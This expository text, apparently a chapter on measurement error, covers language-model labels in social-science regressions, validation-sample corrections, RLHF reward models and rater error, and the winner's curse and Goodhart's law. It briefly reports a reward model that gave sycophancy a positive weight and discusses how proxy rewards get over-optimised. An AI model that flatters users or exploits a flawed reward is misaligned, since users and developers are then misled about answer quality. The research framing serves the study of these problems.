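The second regression matters even when the labels are highly accurate. Hullman and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size, where x is 1 in one group and 0 in the other. The labels are too high by δ/2 on average in the first group and too low by δ/2 in the second. The average error is zero, but the slope of the error on x is

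Cov(x, y − s)/Var(x) = (δ/4)/(1/4) = δ

and the estimated difference between the groups is off by the full δ.

With yes-or-no labels, δ can be large even when most labels are correct. Suppose half of all bills in Congress concern health, whichever party sponsors them, and a model labels 90% of each party's bills correctly. If all its mistakes on Democrats' bills are false positives and all its mistakes on Republicans' bills are false negatives, the labels put the health share at 60% for Democrats and 40% for Republicans. The overall share is correct, but the 20-point gap between the parties comes entirely from labeling errors. Labels with accuracy a in both groups can shift the gap by up to 2(1 − a), so even 95% accuracy allows a false gap of 10 points.

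A validation sample of 200 bills from each party would show an average error of about +10 points for Democrats and −10 for Republicans. Subtracting the 20-point difference from the estimated gap would bring it back to about zero. The standard error would be about 3 points, compared with 5 for an estimate from the 400 trusted labels alone.

The same method helps when an economist averages the labels by year and uses the annual series as an outcome. Dell and Rambachan point out that correcting each year's average removes the systematic part of the error and leaves roughly classical noise, which does not bias the slopes of a linear regression.

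### How much the model and the prompt matter

Real errors also vary with the predictors, though they are rarely as neatly opposed as in the invented example. Ludwig and colleagues asked four language models to label the topics of 10,000 congressional bills, using many different prompts, and regressed each set of labels on facts about the sponsor. With the highest and lowest 5% of results excluded, the estimated effect of a Democratic sponsor on the probability that a bill concerned health ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. For bills on government operations, it ranged from −1.4 to +0.3 points, so the choice of model and prompt could change the sign.

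Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested this on a much larger scale. In the replication mentioned earlier, they used 18 language models, with several prompts per task, on 37 labeling tasks from 21 social science studies, producing 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with human labels and one with each set of model labels, and checked whether each model-label result matched the human-label result in statistical significance and sign.

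Labels from GPT-4o, the best model in the test, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, conclusions based on GPT-4o's labels were wrong 31% of the time, and those based on the smallest models' labels were wrong about half the time. On one task, labels that scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

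For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction.

The 31% probably overstates the harm. The regression with human labels is itself only an estimate, and a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion. Error rates were highest near the 5% threshold, but they remained substantial far from it, and borderline p-values cannot explain reversed signs. The models tested are also well behind today's best. Larger models did better, though with diminishing returns. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters reduced the error rate of Meta's Llama models by only five points.

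Ludwig and colleagues used the congressional bills, all of which trained annotators had already labeled by hand, to test whether validation solves the problem. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and counted how often a 95% confidence interval contained the coefficient estimated from the human labels on all 10,000 bills.

| Model | Uncorrected, median | Uncorrected, 5th percentile | Corrected, median | Corrected, 5th percentile |
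|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

The percentiles are over combinations of topic, predictor and prompt. The typical uncorrected interval from GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini was nearly as good as a corrected one, but in the worst combinations the uncorrected intervals missed the answer a third of the time or more. Without trusted labels, a researcher cannot tell which kind they have. In every combination, the corrected estimates were also more precise on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone.

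Correction also removes most of the incentive to search through prompts, because corrected estimates converge on the same number whichever prompt is used. But a small validation sample still provides little information. Baumann and colleagues found that correction reduced false positives to the intended rate but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. These misses are better seen as reflecting real uncertainty, since the uncorrected intervals were narrow only because they did not account for errors in the labels.

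### Which cases to check

A validation sample can include some kinds of cases more often than others, as long as the analyst knows the probabilities. Dell and Rambachan require the trusted labels to be missing at random, meaning that among cases with the same observed characteristics, whether somebody checks a case must be unrelated to its trusted label and its content. Every case must also have some chance of being checked. A checked case that had probability π of being checked gets weight 1/π in the correction.

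Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 articles contain the word "uncertainty", and the readers check 200 of these and 200 of the other 90,000. The model overstates the share of relevant articles by 20 points in the first group and 2 points in the second. A simple average over the 400 checked articles would give a correction of 11 points, but the right correction is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 points. Weighting each checked article by 1/π, which is 50 in the first group and 450 in the second, gives 3.8.

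If the readers had checked only articles containing the word, no weights could have helped, because the sample would contain no information about the other 90,000. Researchers who study rare topics often choose articles by keyword. Darmon and colleagues describe a similar problem at Meta, where the posts people have reviewed may come from a queue full of content already flagged as suspicious. Correcting with such a sample can leave the bias unchanged or increase it.

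### Outcomes measured from space

Economists use satellite images to measure outcomes such as forest cover, crop yields and poverty in places that surveys seldom reach. Errors in these measurements can bias a regression. In an example from *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025), a map may show too much forest far from roads and too little near them. If true forest cover is 60% near roads and 80% far from them, but the map shows 55% and 85%, a study of how roads affect forests overstates the difference by half. The paper provides a test for this kind of bias and a way to calculate how many ground measurements a researcher needs.

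Ground measurements are harder to get than labels for articles. A person can label an article by reading it, but measuring a household's consumption requires more than a nighttime image of its village. Researchers therefore often have trusted data only from another region or period, and must assume that something learned from those data also holds in the setting they are studying.

Dell and Rambachan distinguish two such assumptions, which can give very different answers. Suppose that in a region with ground data, farmers burned 30% of fields after the harvest. The satellite flagged 80% of the burned fields and 10% of the others. In a second region without ground data, the satellite flagged 45% of fields.

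- If a flag means the same thing in both regions, 77% of flagged fields and 9% of unflagged ones were burned. The estimate for the second region is 0.45 × 77% + 0.55 × 9%, or about 40%.
- If the satellite makes the same mistakes in both regions, the share burned, θ, satisfies 0.45 = 0.8θ + 0.1(1 − θ), so θ is 50%.

Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, use the second assumption because burning causes the smoke in the image. The choice of assumption affects the estimated effect of a policy. If a program in the second region cuts burning from 50% to 30%, the share of fields flagged falls from 45% to 31%. The second method recovers the full 20-point effect. The first finds only about 10 points, because a flagged field is less likely to have been burned when burning is rarer. The second assumption can also fail, for instance if the regions'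 images come from different sensors.

### Several imperfect measures

Without any trusted labels, an analyst can try to estimate the error rates from disagreements among several error-prone measures. For a yes-or-no outcome, three measures are enough if their mistakes are independent given the true answer. There are seven unknowns: the true share of yeses and two error rates for each measure. Three measures can produce eight patterns of answers, such as yes-yes-no, and because the pattern frequencies add up to one, they provide seven separate numbers. Two measures are not enough because they provide only three numbers for five unknowns. As in the job-change model, each measure must also be better than chance.

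The method's weak point is its assumption that the measures make mistakes independently, because it treats any agreement between them as evidence about the truth. If three language models all mislabel the same 10% of articles and get the rest right, they never disagree, and the method estimates an error rate of zero for each. Language models trained on overlapping text tend to share mistakes, and Dell and Rambachan cite research in which more capable models made more similar mistakes. Rewording the prompt for a single model is even less likely to produce independent mistakes.

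Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, weaken the assumption by requiring independence only among texts with similar observed features, such as length, style and subject. If every model makes more errors on long, technical articles, the analyst can compare those articles with each other. With more than three measures, the analyst can also test whether the pattern of disagreements is consistent with independence. The method handles shared difficulty well, but it cannot correct for a mistake that all the models make on the same group of articles, because the analyst cannot detect that mistake from their answers.

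Measures from different kinds of sources are more promising. For example, county records of disaster losses depend on how well each county collects data, while readings from physical sensors do not. In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) use such measures to separate real differences in damage from differences in reporting. They assume that whatever distorts the records does not affect the other measures.

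When the errors are only roughly independent, an analyst can assume a limit on how strongly they are related and report the resulting range of estimates. Even a small set of trusted labels is usually more convincing, though, because choosing the labeled cases at random justifies the correction without any theory of how language models make errors.

### The limit of the correction

A validation sample corrects the average recording error, y − s, but not the construct gap, s − y*. If the readers make systematic mistakes, the correction carries those mistakes into the estimate.

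In the newspaper example, suppose the readers' rules wrongly leave out state policy. Of the 400 checked articles, 20 discuss uncertainty about state policy alone. The readers marked all 20 as no, and the model marked them as yes. Under rules that included state policy, the readers would have marked 116 articles as yes instead of 96, and the correction would have been (116 − 120)/400, or −1 point, for a share of 31%. The model's uncorrected 32% was therefore closer to the share the economist wanted to measure than the corrected 26%. A larger validation sample under the old rules would only have made the economist more confident in the 26%. To fix the estimate, the economist has to rewrite the rules and have the readers recheck the 400 articles, but can keep the model's 100,000 labels.

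## Proxy labels as training targets in machine learning

In the newspaper example, an economist used a language model's labels as data. Machine-learning engineers depend on labels in a different way, because they train models to predict them. An engineer who wants to detect abusive posts usually has only moderators' verdicts to learn from, and the designers of the health-cost algorithm used bills. The measured outcome is then a proxy label, the target that the model learns to predict. The econometric results carry over with a change of vocabulary:

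| Econometrics | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Functional form | Model family, such as all neural networks of a given design |
| Measured outcome, y | Proxy label |
| Estimation | Training |
| Fit | Held-out loss, the average loss on labeled cases left out of training |

With squared loss, the best prediction is the conditional mean m(x). For yes-or-no labels, engineers usually minimize cross-entropy, the log loss from Coston's test. If a share m of the labels at a given x are yes and the model predicts a probability q, the average loss is

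−m·ln(q) − (1 − m)·ln(1 − q)

Its derivative with respect to q is −m/q + (1 − m)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = m. With enough data and successful training, a sufficiently flexible model therefore learns the conditional mean of the label under either loss.

As in regression, a larger model usually reduces misspecification and more data reduce sampling error, but neither changes the outcome bias. Held-out loss cannot reveal this bias, because the held-out cases have the same kind of label. Suppose 10% of the posts in a regional dialect are abusive, but moderators misread the dialect and mark 25% of them as abusive. Here are two models' average losses on these posts:

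| Model's prediction | Loss on moderators' labels | Loss on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% abusive | 0.562 | 0.398 |
| 10% abusive | 0.655 | 0.325 |

An engineer who compares held-out losses will choose the first model, and a larger held-out sample will only make the engineer more confident in the choice.

### Learning from comparisons

For some tasks, nothing like a bill or a verdict exists until somebody creates it. Nobody routinely records how good a chatbot's answers are, so developers ask people to compare them. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages:

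1. Engineers train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Engineers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score called a reward.
3. Engineers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of the first stage.

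People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, so comparisons take relatively little effort to collect. But a choice contains little information. As *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, it records which answer the person preferred but not why. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. Somebody asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, more cautious and much longer, and the label doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

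The reward model usually predicts choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the reward. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Engineers choose the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimizing cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, this fitting is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The results on misclassified yes-or-no outcomes therefore apply to reward models too.

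Engineers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward, and train the whole network on the comparisons. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt are meaningful.

### Assumptions about the form and about the choice

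A reward model makes three assumptions about functional form: a single number for each answer can explain all the choices, some network in the chosen family can represent these rewards, and the logistic curve σ links rewards to choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a more general model by assuming that the difference between two answers' scores follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. A normal distribution would give a probit instead.

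Choices can provide evidence against these assumptions. The formula implies that the log odds of preferring A to B, ln[P/(1 − P)], equal r(A) − r(B). The log odds for A over B and for B over C must therefore add up to the log odds for A over C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. In 2,000 simulations of voters who followed the formula exactly, the unexplained share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

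A single score for each language model therefore does not fully fit the votes, but the misfit is tiny. After a rough allowance for chance, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, whereas a fair coin toss contains one bit. The evidence against a single score is also weaker if ties count as half a win for each side.

The remaining assumption about the outcome is that a recorded choice shows which answer the person values more. Xing defines the value of an answer as the judgment a person would reach after taking in everything relevant to it. The true outcome is then the choice the person would make on that basis, and the measured outcome is the choice the person recorded.

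### Random slips

The mildest kind of outcome error is a slip, as when somebody clicks the wrong button. Suppose people record the opposite of their considered choice at a rate e, whatever the two answers are. Write σ for σ(r(A) − r(B)), the probability that the considered choice is A. The earlier formula for misclassification, with both error rates equal to e, then becomes

P = e + (1 − 2e)σ

If e is below one half, P still rises with the reward difference and still equals 50% when the difference is zero. The more valued answer therefore wins most of its comparisons with any other. With e = 10%, the figures are:

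| True reward difference | Considered choice is A | Recorded choice is A | Difference that Bradley–Terry infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 75% | 1.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 2.05 |

Slips mainly reduce the information each comparison provides. For closely matched answers, the engineer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as without slips, where e is the slip rate. When e is 10%, that is 56% more.

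Slips can also distort the fitted rewards, because they shrink large differences proportionally more than small ones. Suppose the true rewards of answers A, B, D and C are 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and people compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. The fitted reward of A is then 2.05 above that of C, but the fitted reward of B is 1.12 + 1.12 = 2.24 above that of C, so the model ranks B over A. The engineer can correct the ranking by adding direct comparisons of A and B, or by including e in the model if its value is known.

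### Errors that follow length, confidence or wording

Other errors depend on what the answers are like. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several common ones, including a preference for longer answers because they look more helpful and for fluent answers that are wrong. Suppose A is short and correct, and B is long, confident and wrong. People who check the facts choose A 95% of the time, and people who don't check choose it 20% of the time. If 30% check, then

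P(A preferred) = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 42.5%

The reward model learns that B is better by 0.30. If everybody had checked the facts and then slipped 10% of the time, A would have won 86% of the comparisons, and collecting more votes would have made it clearer that A is better. When people don't check the facts, more votes make the wrong ranking more certain.

The Bradley–Terry formula can fit perfectly despite an error of this kind. Xing shows that it does when people have a stable liking for a style. If they like an answer's format by an amount t, the fitted reward is the answer's value plus t. Suppose A is more valuable than B by 1, but B's format is more appealing by 1.5. The fitted difference is −0.5, so the model scores B higher. The log odds still add up across every set of answers, and the test that detected a misfit in Chatbot Arena would not detect the error, just as a test of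 linearity does not detect overstatement that rises linearly with schooling.

Uneven attention, by contrast, can make a reward model misrank answers even when the majority votes correctly on every pair. Xing considers three answers, A, B and C, with values of 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that B is better than C, but the advantages of A are hard to notice. In small units, the log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 5 for B over C. No set of rewards reproduces all three numbers. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting rewards are 8/3 for A, 10/3 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. An engineer could avoid this reversal by predicting each pairwise vote separately instead of using a single reward. That would not help with the long, wrong answer above, because there the majority is wrong.

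### Do raters have stable preferences?

A rater's choice can be a poor measurement even when nothing about the answers is misleading, because the rater may have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this problem in the PRISM dataset, where people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100.

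In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave a standard greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the content gave people no basis for a real preference. Because they selected the cases for their inconsistency, the cases illustrate unstable ratings but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

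PluriHarms contains three pairs of requests for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. Only one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, but small differences in meaning could hardly justify gaps that large.

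To see whether such raters affect the overall results, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each person an inconsistency ratio. They sorted the requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and for each person and theme with at least five ratings calculated

variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of the person's ratings drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. People with below-median ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people with above-median ratios. The article's abstract incorrectly describes this gap as the shift from filtering out inconsistent annotators. If both halves rated the same requests, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half the gap, or 6.6 points.

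Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The verdicts came from simulated panels of five people, with 50 as the dividing line, and panels that small are sensitive to who is on them. The article's appendix lists 17 reversals when the panels contained only the more consistent half of annotators and 11 when they contained only the less consistent half. Some of the reversals therefore seem to come from changing the pool of raters, regardless of which half remains.

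The ratio may also reflect how much a person distinguishes mild requests from serious ones. Suppose one person rates five requests about weapons 95 each, while another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because some are much worse than others. The second person's ratings have a higher variance and a lower average, but that person may be the more careful judge. Such differences could partly explain the association between inconsistency and leniency.

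Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering cannot prove that the remaining ratings are valid. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "detailed" may always choose the longer answer and pass every consistency test. The researchers also leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

The same limit applies to comparisons that raters feel sure about. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. When they had first rated one answer only slightly better, they often did not choose the same answer again, so the researchers tested their models only on comparisons where one answer was rated "much better". This removes many unstable labels, but it would not remove a strong, stable preference for long answers.

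### Which errors average out

If raters are inconsistent, the obvious remedy is to collect more labels for each item. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labeling as a form of measurement, which makes it easier to see when this works. In their basic model, the label that a person gives to an item on one occasion is a sum:

label = true label + item error + annotator error + situational error

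Situational error comes from conditions such as tiredness or distraction, and it averages out over many occasions if it has no overall direction. Annotator error is a person's lasting tendency, and it averages out over many people if their tendencies balance. Item error comes from the item, as when a vague claim leads most people to make the same mistake. It remains in the average no matter how many people label the item, and it is that item's outcome bias.

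Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three kinds of error in a dataset where several people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They also extended the model to subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, where the right label may differ from person to person. They offered a way to check whether it is plausible that the same label is right for everyone.

Disagreement in a reward model's training data need not be error. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and choose them 90% of the time, while the other 40% want detail and choose the short answer 10% of the time. The short answer wins 58% of all comparisons, and the reward model assigns it a reward only 0.32 higher. Users therefore seem nearly indifferent, even though each has a strong preference. Every choice may accurately record what the person values. The model is misspecified because it omits who is choosing,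 and the engineer can fix this by adding the user to the predictors.

Situational error does not always average out either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of stressful work may change what raters reward, for example by leading them to prefer a soothing reply to a careful one. Suppose rested raters choose the careful reply 60% of the time and strained raters choose it 40% of the time. If half of the labels come from strained raters, the careful reply wins 50% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the two replies equally. This happens even if the raters work independently, because strain shifts their choices in the same direction.

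Shared working conditions can also make raters' errors correlated, which reduces the information in a sample. If the errors of any two of 50 raters have a correlation of 0.1, the average of all 50 ratings is only as precise as the average from 50/(1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 8.5, independent raters. The usual margin of error, which assumes independent errors, would be much too narrow.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present rater strain as a hypothesis and propose ways to test it, but they have not measured its effect. Most public evidence of strain comes from workers who screen harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare ordinary answers. Preference datasets rarely record workload or breaks, so outsiders cannot easily check for strain.

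### Modeling human error and subtracting it

An engineer might try to correct for human error by modeling it. If raters favor long answers too much, the engineer can estimate how strongly the reward depends on length, then remove that part. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes several published methods that work in roughly this way for features such as length.

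It is hard to decide how much of a feature's effect on the reward to remove. Suppose the reward rises by 0.5 for every extra 100 words. The engineer should subtract all of this increase if the extra words are padding, and none of it if they contain information that people value. People's choices are the same in both cases, so the engineer cannot use them to tell which correction is right. Lamparth and colleagues note that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons however large the sample is, so a misleading feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

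Xing proves this for a general model of error, in which

log odds of choosing A = t + a × (value of A − value of B)

Here a measures how much attention people pay to the values and t is a tendency to choose A for other reasons. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, so the log odds are 0.405. Each of these explanations fits exactly:

| Explanation | Attention, a | Tendency, t | Value of A minus value of B |
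|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 1 | 0 | 0.405 |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 0.1 | 0 | 4.05 |
| B is better, but A looks more appealing | 1 | 1.405 | −1 |

If a and t can differ from pair to pair, the engineer can pick any values for the answers and then find tendencies that make those values fit every recorded choice. A larger reward model cannot help, because all these combinations of values and tendencies predict the same choices.

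The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the point most generally. An AI system with a record of what a person would do in every possible situation could imitate that person perfectly. To do better than the person, it would also need to know which actions were mistakes, and the record doesn't contain that information. Christiano therefore considers the model of mistakes the central part of the problem, and doubts that it is any easier to write than a full model of human behavior.

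The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans show what happens when the model of mistakes is wrong in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from what they do. In one example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting, a model that assumes rational choice with some random noise assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. Once she does it, noise becomes the model's best explanation for the whole sequence, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it began. A second model does better because the researchers included the right kind of mistake in advance. It allows for people who give too much weight to immediate costs, and it never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

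A model can predict behavior accurately and still contain such errors. Steinhardt and Evans also describe somebody who does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts their behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the right goal but a few wrong details could easily predict less accurately.

Skalse and Abate add in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the usual models of behavior are all much simpler than the real relationship between what people want and what they do. One of the most common models, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one. With two options, it gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

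### Evidence from outside the choices

These arguments rule out learning the errors from choices alone, but not from other evidence, which is available for many tasks.

Repeated comparisons can reveal random slips. If a person's considered choice stays the same and slips occur independently at rate e, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 18% therefore implies that e is 10%. A stable bias causes no disagreement, so finding it requires a different test, such as showing people two versions of an answer that have the same content but different lengths. If they consistently prefer the longer version, length biases their choices.

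Experts can supply a validation sample like the one in the newspaper example. Suppose ordinary raters prefer the longer answer in 65% of comparisons, and experts who check the facts prefer it in 52% of a random sample of the same comparisons. The 13-point difference estimates the raters' bias toward length relative to the experts. The engineer can subtract this bias and keep whatever value the experts also see in longer answers. The correction doesn't remove any bias that the experts share.

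Response times may help with differences that people overlook. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference. The response time contained more, since people averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging bars is much simpler than judging answers, so the method still needs testing on real preference data.

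An engineer can also impose an assumption about the direction of the errors. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a language model compared answers using written principles that discouraged sycophancy, or flattering the user. A reward model fitted to those comparisons nevertheless gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers then fitted a version that could not reward undesirable traits. This constraint comes from their view of what is desirable, not the comparisons, and it works only for traits that someone has listed.

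For some tasks, the best evidence comes later, when a programmer runs the code a chatbot wrote or a doctor sees whether a patient recovered. These outcomes are also measured and may be flawed. A program can pass all its tests and still contain a serious error, but a rater's preference for long explanations does not affect the test results.

This evidence is easiest to collect for narrow tasks with quick results. Christiano accepts that simple models of human error can work for a task like driving, but doubts that they would work for designing a city. The results of a city plan take decades to appear, and experts who check the plan today may make the same mistakes as everyone else.

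## Choosing actions by a predicted proxy

Engineers train reward models in order to act on the scores. A chatbot can generate many answers to a question and send the one with the highest score, just as a shop can set whichever price has the highest predicted profit. If a model overrates some actions and underrates others, the errors may cancel out in the average over all actions. But they can still matter a great deal for the choice, because the action with the highest prediction is especially likely to be one that the model overrates.

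Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that management researchers have called the same effect "post-decision surprise" and the "optimizer's curse".

### The best of 1,000 actions

Suppose an analyst chooses among 1,000 actions whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The measured outcome of each action has a fixed bias, drawn independently of its true value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The average bias across the actions is typically less than 0.02. Suppose also that the analyst predicts the measured outcome perfectly.

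The predictions have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the top prediction is about 3.24 × 1.118 = 3.62. For normal variables,

expected true value = prediction × Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(bias)]

which gives 3.62/1.25 = 2.90. The best available action is worth about 3.24.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) defines the size of the curse in three ways. The first is how far the prediction exceeds the true value of the chosen action, which is 0.72. The second is how far it exceeds the true value of the best action, which is 0.38. The third is the 0.34 that the analyst loses by choosing the wrong action. Shrinking every prediction by a fifth would remove the exaggeration but leave the order of the actions unchanged, so the analyst would still lose 0.34.

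Random label noise does similar harm, but more labels can reduce it. Suppose each label also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst averages several labels for each action:

| Labels per action | Noise only: top prediction | Noise only: its true value | Noise and bias: top prediction | Noise and bias: its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 4.86 | 2.16 |
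| 4 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 3.97 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 3.26 | 3.23 | 3.64 | 2.89 |
| Unlimited | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 2.90 |

With four labels per action, noise alone causes as much loss as the bias does. Increasing this to 100 labels nearly eliminates the loss from noise, but the loss from the bias remains.

### Choosing outside the data

A wrong functional form can do more damage than either, even if every outcome is measured correctly. Suppose a shop's true average profit from spending x on advertising is x − x²/4, and past spending was spread evenly between 0 and 1. The least-squares line through these data is 1/24 + 0.75x. Between 0 and 1, this line stays within 0.042 of the true average profit and accounts for over 99% of its variation.

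Now suppose the shop can spend anything from 0 to 4 and chooses the amount with the highest predicted profit. Because the fitted line rises, that amount is x = 4, where the predicted profit is 3.04. The true profit there is 0, while x = 2 would have earned 1. The error at x = 4 is 73 times the largest error within the range of the data.

A few trials near x = 4 would reveal the mistake. To find x = 2, the shop also needs a curved model, and adding a quadratic term is enough in this case. But curvature is hard to estimate from a narrow range of x. With 100 observations between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the coefficient on x² is 0.13, about half the coefficient's magnitude (−0.25). Spreading 100 observations over the range from 0 to 4 reduces it to 0.008.

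Neither remedy corrects outcome bias. Suppose the shop's records leave out returned goods and so overstate profit by x/2. The measured mean is then 1.5x − x²/4, which peaks at x = 3. If the shop fits a quadratic model to unlimited data from the whole range, it will choose x = 3 and expect a profit of 2.25. The true profit at x = 3 is 0.75, less than the shop would have earned at x = 2.

### Biases that change no choice

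If the records overstate profit by 0.5 at every level of spending, the measured peak stays at x = 2 and the shop makes the right choice. The same is true of any bias that leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, such as one that shrinks all differences by a fifth. A constant bias can still affect whether the shop advertises at all. If the campaign has a fixed cost of 1.2, the recorded gain is 0.3, but the shop actually loses 0.2.

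However, the bias must preserve the ranking of average outcomes. A measure can keep every individual outcome in order and still reverse the order of two averages, as with the happiness scores.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for two reward functions to rank all policies identically when an agent makes a series of decisions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy earns them. Each reward function can therefore be treated as a direction in space. The rankings are identical only if the angle between the two directions is zero, once differences that cannot affect the ranking are removed.

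Many errors also do little harm because they concern actions that nobody would choose. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models that misrank the best answers with others that misrank the worst. Suppose one model reverses the order of the better half of answers and another reverses the order of the worse half. Both rank 75% of all pairs correctly, but the first gives its top score to an average answer, while the second gives it to the best one. Zhang and colleagues calculate that correctly ranking only the top 10% of answers is enough for nearly optimal results once selection is moderately strong.

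### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove when this happens in a simple model. The measure (the measured outcome) equals the goal (the true outcome) plus an independent discrepancy (the outcome error). They keep only the cases in which the measure exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold. The result depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

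| Goal | Discrepancy | Expected goal as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back toward 0.5 |

A normal distribution has a light tail. If the analyst in the earlier example chooses among a million actions instead of 1,000, the top prediction rises from 3.62 to 5.44 and the chosen action's true value rises from 2.90 to 4.35. Among the selected cases, the correlation between measure and goal approaches zero very slowly.

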